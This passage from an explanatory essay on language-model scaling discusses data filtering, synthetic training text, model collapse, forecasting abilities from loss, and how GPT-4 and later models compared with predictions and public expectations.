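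In this setting, averaging the parameters of the eight models took less compute than distillation. It produced one model that scored 41.3% and needed no more compute to run than the original. Averaging failed for models trained from scratch, with scores dropping close to chance.

Tuning would be a serious obstacle for frontier models. The loss fell steadily with model size only when the team searched for the best settings at each size. When they used the smallest model's weight decay for the larger ones, the steady fall disappeared. A developer can't train a model with trillions of parameters dozens of times to find the right value. Developers may be able to avoid that search, since the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 when parameters and text grew together, but the team observed this in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

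If the full fivefold saving held at scale, it would delay the point at which training uses up the stock of text by only about two years, because demand for text is growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

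## Can filtered, rewritten or machine-written text make up for a shortage?

In the Chinchilla law, a page of spam counts as much as a page from a physics textbook, although a model learns far more from the textbook. A developer who can't collect more text can still discard the worst pages, or use a model to rewrite them or write new ones.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves better tokens but fewer of them, so training has to repeat them sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and tried a popular filter that keeps a tenth of them.

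When training used 128 million examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered pairs scored an average of 7.5 points higher on 18 tasks than those trained on the unfiltered pairs. Beyond 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pairs gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the unfiltered set.

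Their explanation starts from a power law, error = a × n^b + d, where n is the number of examples seen and b is negative. The further b is from zero, the more useful the examples. They assume that b halves with every τ repeats, so a good example is worth no more than a fresh mediocre one after k repeats, where

k = τ × log₂(b of good examples / b of mediocre examples)

If the good examples start out twice as useful, they lose their advantage after τ repeats, or after 2τ if they start out four times as useful. A developer with more compute should therefore filter less. In another test, keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best for a run of 32 million examples, while keeping the top 40% worked best for 640 million.

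The crossing point may be quite different for language models, because these image models learn by comparing examples with each other. But the same reasoning should apply to them, so the amount of usable text should grow with the compute available for training.

### What cleaner text does to the constants

If the exponents of a scaling law come from the text, as some theories hold, then changing the text might change them. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this at Meta with 23 versions of the same web crawl. They made 14 by filtering and nine by having a model rewrite pages or write textbook chapters based on them. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, then fitted the Chinchilla law separately to each version. These are some of the results:

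| Training text | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, duplicates left in | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.171 | 0.50 |
| Filtered, exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.156 | 0.05 |
| Filtered, near-duplicates removed | 3,247 | 0.38 | 187 | 0.160 | 0.13 |
| Web crawl from the rewriting experiments | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.321 | 1.42 |
| The same, one-third rewritten as questions and answers | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 |

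Removing exact duplicates cut B by nearly two-thirds but also lowered β, which makes the data term shrink more slowly as tokens are added. On these figures, removing duplicates is still a clear gain, because the lower β would outweigh the lower B only at about 10³⁰ tokens. Rewriting a third of the text raised both B and β. At 100 billion tokens, this lowers the data term from 1.24 to 0.85. Reaching 0.85 with the original text alone would take about 3.2 times as many tokens.

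The paper also reports that removing exact duplicates leaves 83% of the text but makes training 100 times as compute-efficient. Removing near-duplicates as well reportedly adds another factor of 10, yet the paper puts the total gain at 300 times, not 1,000. These estimates extend fitted curves far beyond the experiments, and the fits are uncertain. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues report that 59% of their fits gave an irreducible loss below 0.1, which they consider theoretically impossible. They found the same general trends with a more stable fitting method, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

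The ranking of the datasets also changed with scale, so the filter that works best in small experiments may not be the best for a large run. For the text without exact duplicates, the best number of tokens grew as C^0.69, where C is compute, so ten times the compute would call for 4.9 times as much text, compared with about three times under the usual rule. If that held at large scale, a developer with cleaner text would run out of it sooner. But each run used its text only once, so the study doesn't show how well cleaner text works when it is repeated.

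### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much past progress came from better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published training recipe and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

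At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models matched 3.7 times as much. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The compute budget was about one fifty-millionth of what Grok 4 used. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText had about 9 billion tokens, so no collection would have run short at that ratio. The estimate therefore reflects the quality of the collections more than their size.

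Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio holds for large models. Poor text may do little harm to a large model, which has more capacity to spare than a small one. Strict filtering would also force a large model to train on the same text for dozens of epochs. Many improvements in model design, such as mixtures of experts and methods that keep training stable, were valuable because they made bigger runs possible, and a test at 10¹⁹ operations can't detect that benefit.

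Their result still matters for the future. If better data drove most of the progress, and developers have already done most of the useful filtering, that source of progress will run out unless synthetic text can replace it. The researchers did not test synthetic text but say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

### Kinds of synthetic text

- **Rephrased pages.** A model rewrites an existing page, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The facts should stay the same.
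- **Generated textbooks and problems.** A model writes new material from a topic, an outline or a short passage. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known.
- **Checked solutions.** A model writes an answer that a program can test. For example, it translates a Python function into C++, and the developer runs both versions to see whether they agree.

Rephrasing is the easiest to do on a large scale because the web already supplies the topics. Tramel (2026), who works on synthetic data at the chip company NVIDIA, points out in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that nobody has to list everything a model ought to know. The categories overlap. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, for example, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary pretraining documents into training material for mathematical reasoning.

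### How much it helps, and in what proportion

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They generated the synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter model. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

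The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages that a good filter would have removed. The benefit also looked weaker for larger models than for larger amounts of data, although the mixtures still beat plain web text.

When Kang and colleagues searched for the best proportion, it settled at around 30% for rephrased text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, got their best results with 60% to 80%. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 tests. A good filtered web collection, DCLM, scored 13.77. These are the scores for pages rewritten in four formats:

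| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The two studies probably disagree about the proportion because they measured different things. Kang's team measured loss on varied human writing, which a model learns to predict best by training on human writing. Niklaus's team used tests, many of which have a question format similar to that of the synthetic text. With a better generator, the table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points. That raised the overall average by 1.6 points, about half of their best dataset's total gain over DCLM. Synthetic text did worse than DCLM on two tests of everyday common sense.

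The most useful result for a developer short of text is that pages a filter would reject can improve training once they are rewritten. Training on low-quality web pages gave a score of 8.83, compared with 11.82 for high-quality pages. Replacing half of the high-quality pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score to 12.99. Filters discard most of the web, so rewriting could recover a good deal of text that estimates of the usable stock leave out.

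The model that generates the text need not be large. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit above about a billion parameters, and Kang's team found none above 8 billion. Variety seems to matter more. One generator followed the instructions for mathematics problems perfectly, but over three-quarters of its outputs began with the same word. Another gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better.

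Niklaus's team repeated the comparison with four model sizes, from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, and found a gain of about five points at every size. But every model trained on 21 billion tokens, so the largest had only 3.4 tokens per parameter. Neither study tested models close to the size of a frontier model.

### When human text really is scarce

Most of these experiments had plenty of web text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used only 200 million human-written tokens, the same limit as in their earlier work on training methods. Their baseline, a 300-million-parameter model with well-tuned weight decay and repetition, reached a loss of 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times and mixed the rewrites into the training data.

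The loss on human text fell to 3.41, about what the baseline recipe would reach with 1.48 times as much human text. The loss had almost stopped falling by the 32nd version. By then the generator had written about 3.7 billion tokens, which lowered the loss about as much as 96 million more human tokens would have, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to replace one human token.

Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument", with the original at the end, raised the saving to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting generated reasoning that leads from one piece to the next raised it to 1.80 times. A saving of 1.80 times would delay the exhaustion of text by eight or nine months if it held at scale.

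*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports that when human text is limited, adding synthetic text works better than just repeating the human text. In its experiments, making the synthetic text, including training the generator, took 27% of total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion. Compute is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, particularly as one generator's text can be used to train many models.

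### What large open models disclose

Developers already use synthetic text in large amounts. By Tramel's figures, about 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4, or some 400 billion tokens, was synthetic. NVIDIA's open dataset Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, and Qwen3's developers used trillions of synthetic tokens. Kimi K2's developers found that training on ten different rephrasings once each worked at least as well as training on one rephrasing ten times.

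These disclosures show that developers think synthetic text is worth having, but not how much it helped, because nobody has published an otherwise identical model trained without it.

### Model collapse

Synthetic text might also do harm. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each learning from the output of the one before. According to Tramel's summary, the models lost rare material first and their output became more and more uniform, an effect called model collapse.

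When each model in a series is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs once in a million tokens, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million tokens. There is a 37% chance that the phrase won't appear. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later model.

In Shumailov's setup, each new batch of text replaced the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that this is unrealistic because the old human text doesn't disappear. It found that if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it, the error levels off instead of growing. Some earlier researchers had concluded that keeping the old data only delays collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team thought those researchers' results showed a plateau.

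*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) puts a number on the plateau for a broad class of statistical models. The simplest case is estimating an average:

1. The first model estimates the average from a batch of real data. Call the variance of its error v.
2. If each new model sees only a batch generated by the previous one, it inherits the old error and adds a fresh error with variance v. After ten generations, the total is 10v.
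3. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch is only 1/k of the data, so it adds only v/k². The total is v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6 times v, or about 1.64v.

So the damage is limited even though the share of real data falls towards zero. But the calculation assumes that the model is suitable and that developers train on all the data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

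*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its mathematical models, mixing in synthetic data does lasting harm unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing, and the harm can be greater for larger models. But its comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has run out of human text instead chooses between adding synthetic text and adding nothing.

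Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that some researchers use the term for any loss of quality, and others only for error that grows without limit. It also argues that a result showing that enough real data prevents collapse does not prove that collapse is inevitable without it. People are still writing, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) calculates how much weight new real data needs in each round of training to prevent collapse.

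Kang's experiments trained real language models on synthetic text, but only for a single round. Models trained on rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, and most mixtures had a lower estimated irreducible loss than web text alone. Training on textbook-style text did cause some of the predicted damage, especially with small amounts of data. That fits the theory reasonably well, because a rephrased page keeps much of the variety of its source, while a generated textbook has only the variety its generator can supply. Nobody has run many rounds at a realistic scale.

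### Can a model add information it doesn't have?

A more basic objection to synthetic text comes from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. If a developer trains a model on some text and the model then writes more, the new text can't contain more information about the world than the original did, so it's unclear how training on it could help.

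Machine-written text often draws on information from outside the scarce human text. In the 2026 experiments of Kim and colleagues, the generator had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times as many as the 200 million human tokens used. A developer can also bring in outside evidence by checking the output against measurements or expert judgement.

Selecting from a model's outputs can add a lot of information even when the check returns only pass or fail. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, picking out the correct attempt supplies about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and training on it makes success more likely next time. This works well for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but much less well for history or medicine. It also can't select an answer the model never produces.

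The other answer is that the theorem doesn't account for the effort of working things out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in theory a list of best moves adds no information. A learner with limited time would still find the list extremely useful. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Kolter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. Unlike ordinary information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone and depends on the order of the data. Kim's team suggests that this may be why megadocuments work best with the original last, since reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions of it is harder than summarising it and may teach more.

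This answers the objection in principle, but it is less clear how much a model can gain from its own text in practice. Kim's team cites work in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. However, the gain they had found from training a student on its teacher's text vanished when they combined many such students into an ensemble. Text from the outside generator still lowered the ensemble's predicted limit by at least 0.12. They take this as a sign that rephrasing offers a different kind of benefit, but the outside generator's extra knowledge could also explain the result.

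Two findings count against that explanation. Larger generators, which store more knowledge, produced no better text than small ones. And the benefit grew when Kim's team made the student model five times as large, which left it less to learn from the generator. A direct test would train the generator on the same limited text as the student, but the team says this was too expensive at the scale needed for a good generator. That test would match the situation of the leading developers if they ran out of human text, because their best generators would already have learned from all of it.

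## What does a small fall in loss do for a model's abilities?

Many of the gains and penalties calculated so far are a few hundredths or thousandths of a unit of loss. People who use a chatbot notice whether it can fix their code rather than what its loss is, and a loss forecast isn't enough to predict whether it can.

### An average over every token

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, including the many that any decent model finds easy, while a task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose the loss falls by 0.034, which is what Chinchilla would gain from four times the compute. If every token improves equally, a token that had a probability of 50% now has 51.7%. If the whole improvement comes from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens falls by 3.4, which would raise a probability of 3% to 90%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the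 model may have learned to do something new. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, that two models with equal losses, spread differently over the tokens, can differ in ability.

One remedy is to measure loss only on the tokens that depend on the ability being studied. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this for the use of distant context in long documents. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from a nearby chunk, and the researchers measure loss only on tokens for which the full text clearly helps. They skipped documents with fewer than ten such tokens because the results were unstable. A model could get much better at using distant context in documents like those without visibly changing the average loss over all tokens.

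### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) still contains the best public test of a forecast made in advance. The company fitted a power law with a floor, loss = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training set, and the result matched the prediction.

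OpenAI also forecast a coding score, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work, and the team found roughly that

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

On this scale, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

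OpenAI's GPT-4 results are good evidence that loss stayed on its curve across a ten-thousandfold range of compute, although OpenAI published graphs without error figures. The coding forecast is more limited because it covers only problems that every model used to make the forecast solved at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore can't be used to predict an ability that the small models lack entirely. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, its earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

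The gains also varied widely between exams. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. On the Advanced Placement exam in English Language, both models scored 2 out of 5.

### From loss to test scores

Gadre and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of forecast. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text and at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Loss stayed predictable in overtrained models because, on logarithmic axes, a higher ratio shifts the line relating compute to reducible loss but hardly changes its slope. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using runs with a three-hundredth of the compute.

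They then fitted a formula for the average error rate on a set of tests:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Under this formula, each 0.1 reduction in loss lowers the error rate by more than the previous one, so gains in test scores need not shrink as quickly as the reductions in loss.

To test it, they predicted the scores of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from runs with a twentieth of its compute or less. The table gives the size of the miss as a percentage of the actual error rate:

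| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecasts were excellent for the average across tests but often useless for single tests, presumably because misses in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. But the forecast's error for the average rose from 0.05% to 10.6% when the team left the largest model out of the fit.

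In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tests from which those 17 came. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the others, scores declined, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Some of these tests were probably too hard for such small models, and Gadre's team had kept only the tests on which a 154-million-parameter model beat guessing by at least ten points. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because CommonsenseQA passed this filter and still had no steady trend. In another team's experiments, which offered more answer choices, it followed a clean trend.

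Lourie and colleagues also found that the relationship between loss and ability depends on which unseen text is used to measure the loss. At the same loss on web pages, models trained on one web collection scored higher on a reading test than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code.

Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that this holds across changes in size, training settings, network design and even tokeniser. But developers can't use this finding to predict what models will be able to do at a loss that none has yet reached. The same-data condition also makes a shortage of text harder to plan for, because a developer who runs out of web pages and turns to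 rewritten or synthetic text can no longer assume that a given loss brings the same abilities as before.

### Can anyone forecast a single test?

Hu and colleagues tested how well a perfect forecast of the loss would predict test scores. They gave an S-shaped formula the true loss at each later point in a training run, and its predictions for 66 tests were still off by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Their alternative, a small neural network, was off by 2.0 points. It used the test scores from the first fifth of the run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens.

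On eight of the ten tests or groups of tests reported separately, the network without individual token probabilities predicted better from past scores alone than from past scores and the average loss. So the token probabilities held useful information that the average had lost. But the network was forecasting the rest of a run from its first fifth, which is easier than predicting a much larger model's scores from those of small models.

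Real loss forecasts also have errors. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to published models and concluded that an error of about 4% is usually the best one can expect. At a loss of 2, a 4% error is 0.08, more than twice the fall of 0.034 in the example above.

A team at Apple avoids the problem by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from compute:

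−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

They rescale accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and fit A and α separately for each test. The formula gives the S-shaped curve seen on many tests, where accuracy rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near a perfect score. For models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, its forecasts for 12 tests were off by an average of 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

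This shows that scores on single tests can sometimes be predicted, at least for small increases in compute. The predicted runs used at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, far short of the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The team also fitted the formula only to scores at least five points above guessing, and kept the data and training method the same across runs, while both vary between rival developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that even models trained with similar compute differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions.

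### Abilities that appear suddenly

Forecasting is hardest when small models show no sign of an ability. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tests on which models score close to chance until they reach a certain size, then improve sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has 20 tokens and counts only when all of them are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p²⁰:

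| Probability of each token | Score on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

The model improves steadily, but its score seems to rise suddenly. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate the probability of a correct answer instead of the score, much as OpenAI did with the logarithm of the pass rate.

That doesn't work for every test. Krajewski and colleagues mention evidence of genuine breaks, where an ability appears only once the loss falls below a threshold, and Lourie and colleagues cite abilities that still emerge suddenly when scored in other ways. In those cases, forecasters have nothing to extrapolate from small runs.

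### Small gains per step, much longer tasks

The same multiplication is behind an argument that diminishing returns are partly an illusion. Suppose a task takes many steps and a model completes each one correctly with probability p. It completes t steps in a row with probability p^t, so the length it can complete half the time is

steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
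|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's economic value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, further scaling may be worth its cost even when scores on short tests barely rise.

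The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. The team's experiments show that the first assumption can be badly wrong. The team gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

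All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Yet even the best of the main group, with 32 billion parameters, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the chance to fall that low. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers there were, the worse the models did at turn 100, so mistakes led to more mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this. Models trained to reason in writing before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

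The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their reasoning, several large models managed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would require a success rate per step of 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.99% for GPT-5, a difference that would be hard to detect in a test of single steps.

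Sinha and colleagues say that success at adding up numbers is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. In real work, steps vary in difficulty and a model can often notice and undo a mistake, which would let it go further than the formula implies. Still, the formula may describe practical work reasonably well. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord summarises his finding that a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need can explain why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. By that rule, a model that completes hour-long tasks half the time completes nine-minute tasks 90% of the time, but reaches 99% only on tasks of under a minute. A user who needs reliability will therefore gain much less from the improvement than the task length at 50% success suggests.

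### What it costs to double the length

Ord's objection to optimism about scaling is that each equal gain takes many times more compute than the last. This objection still applies under the long-task formula. When errors are rare, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length means halving the error rate. If the error rate fell with compute as slowly as the loss does in the 2020 law, halving it would take a million times the compute. If it fell like the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla law, halving it would take 49 times the compute.

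In the more favourable case, three successive tenfold increases in compute raise the length from 69 steps to 104, then 157, then 236. As Sinha and colleagues argue, each increase adds more steps than the one before. But each also requires ten times as much compute, so the compute needed for each extra step keeps rising. Length would grow in proportion to compute only if the error rate fell tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, and the loss falls far more slowly than that.

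Nobody has shown that errors per step follow the loss, and actual progress has been faster than the refitted law would predict if they did. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year. Dividing the logarithm of 3.3 by the logarithm of 12 gives an exponent of about 0.48, so ten times the effective compute went with tasks about three times as long, compared with 1.5 times under the refitted law. The comparison is rough because METR tests finished systems, which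 owe part of their ability to training after pretraining.

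## Did successive models fall short of the predictions, or of public expectations?

Developers almost never published losses, so most people judged each new model by what it could do and by what its maker had led them to expect. In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plots these losses, which it calls log-perplexity, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to the newest systems. Every model predicted the same unseen text, taken from OpenAI's own code.

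On code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%). OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 (47%) began solving open problems in mathematics. Code is more predictable than web pages, so these losses are not comparable with the Chinchilla losses of around 2.

The next table compares this record with the drop in loss that the refitted Chinchilla law implies for web text. The calculation uses GPT-3's published size and data, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, and an assumed 20 training tokens per parameter for GPT-4 and later models.

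| Step | Growth in pretraining compute | Implied fall in loss | Public expectation | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | About 70 times | 0.11 | Rumours of near-human intelligence | Loss matched OpenAI's forecast |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 10 times | 0.03 | Another leap of the same size | Lower loss on code, no forecast to compare |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | Probably a decrease | A rise | An expert in every field | Higher test scores; GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's |
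| Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Not published | Unknown | Mixed, after a year of talk about a wall | Higher test scores, no loss |
| GPT-5 to OpenAI's models of late 2026 | Not published | Unknown | More pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 | Loss fell below 0.8 |

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 was a disappointment at first. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when OpenAI posted the paper in May 2020, many readers scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. By early 2023 expectations were so high that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people were "begging to be disappointed" by GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of scaling, had expected little and had declared in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall.

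The formula implied that loss would fall by 0.11, more than half of GPT-3's reducible loss. About a seventh of this fall was a one-time gain from correcting the balance between parameters and training text, since GPT-3 had only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

GPT-4's loss matched the curve that OpenAI had fitted beforehand, and the model also impressed the public. The step to GPT-4 is the only one in the table with both a published forecast and a published result.

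### What employees said about Orion

In November 2024, several news outlets, citing unnamed employees, reported that the next generation of models was disappointing the companies building it. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes their claims. OpenAI's new model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Training on synthetic data had also made Orion too similar to older models. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than its developers had expected, despite more data and compute. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, whose performance did not justify its size and cost.

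None of these reports included a loss, but the employees' accounts of Orion are close to what the law predicts. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, its final loss should have been 0.028 below GPT-4's, about a quarter of the previous step's fall. DeepMind's original constants give the same proportion. A quarter of the way through the run, Orion should have been only 0.011 ahead of GPT-4, close enough to call a match. The learning rate is also still high at that stage, which makes the loss look worse. The rest of the run should have lowered the loss by only another 0.017.

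So employees could have made much the same complaints whether Orion followed the curve exactly or fell below it. Their expectations probably came from the previous leap and from Altman, who had reportedly told staff in May that Orion would likely be significantly better than the last flagship.

Altman replied publicly, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said his company saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that "it could stop at any time." Both men had companies to finance, and neither gave figures to support his claim. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, so at least part of the employees' account was right. The company's next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025.

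### Sutskever and "peak data"

Even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the leading advocates of scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and everyone was now looking for the next thing.

A month later, at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference, he said the reason was that compute keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called this "peak data" and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 instead of the 2010s, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

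Sutskever's claim that results had plateaued is about the scaling curve, while "peak data" is about the supply of training data. He offered no measurements to show a plateau. He also had an interest in scale mattering less, because he had left OpenAI in May 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which had much less money than its rivals. "Peak data" looks premature as a description of what developers did next. The largest disclosed training set more than doubled in the year to April 2025, although some of the new tokens were synthetic. His prediction that pretraining "as we know it" would end is hard to test, because any change of method could count as fulfilling it.

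### GPT-4.5 had a bad reception and a good loss

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company described it as its largest model but published no compute figure. The estimate that it used ten times GPT-4's compute comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times as much compute.

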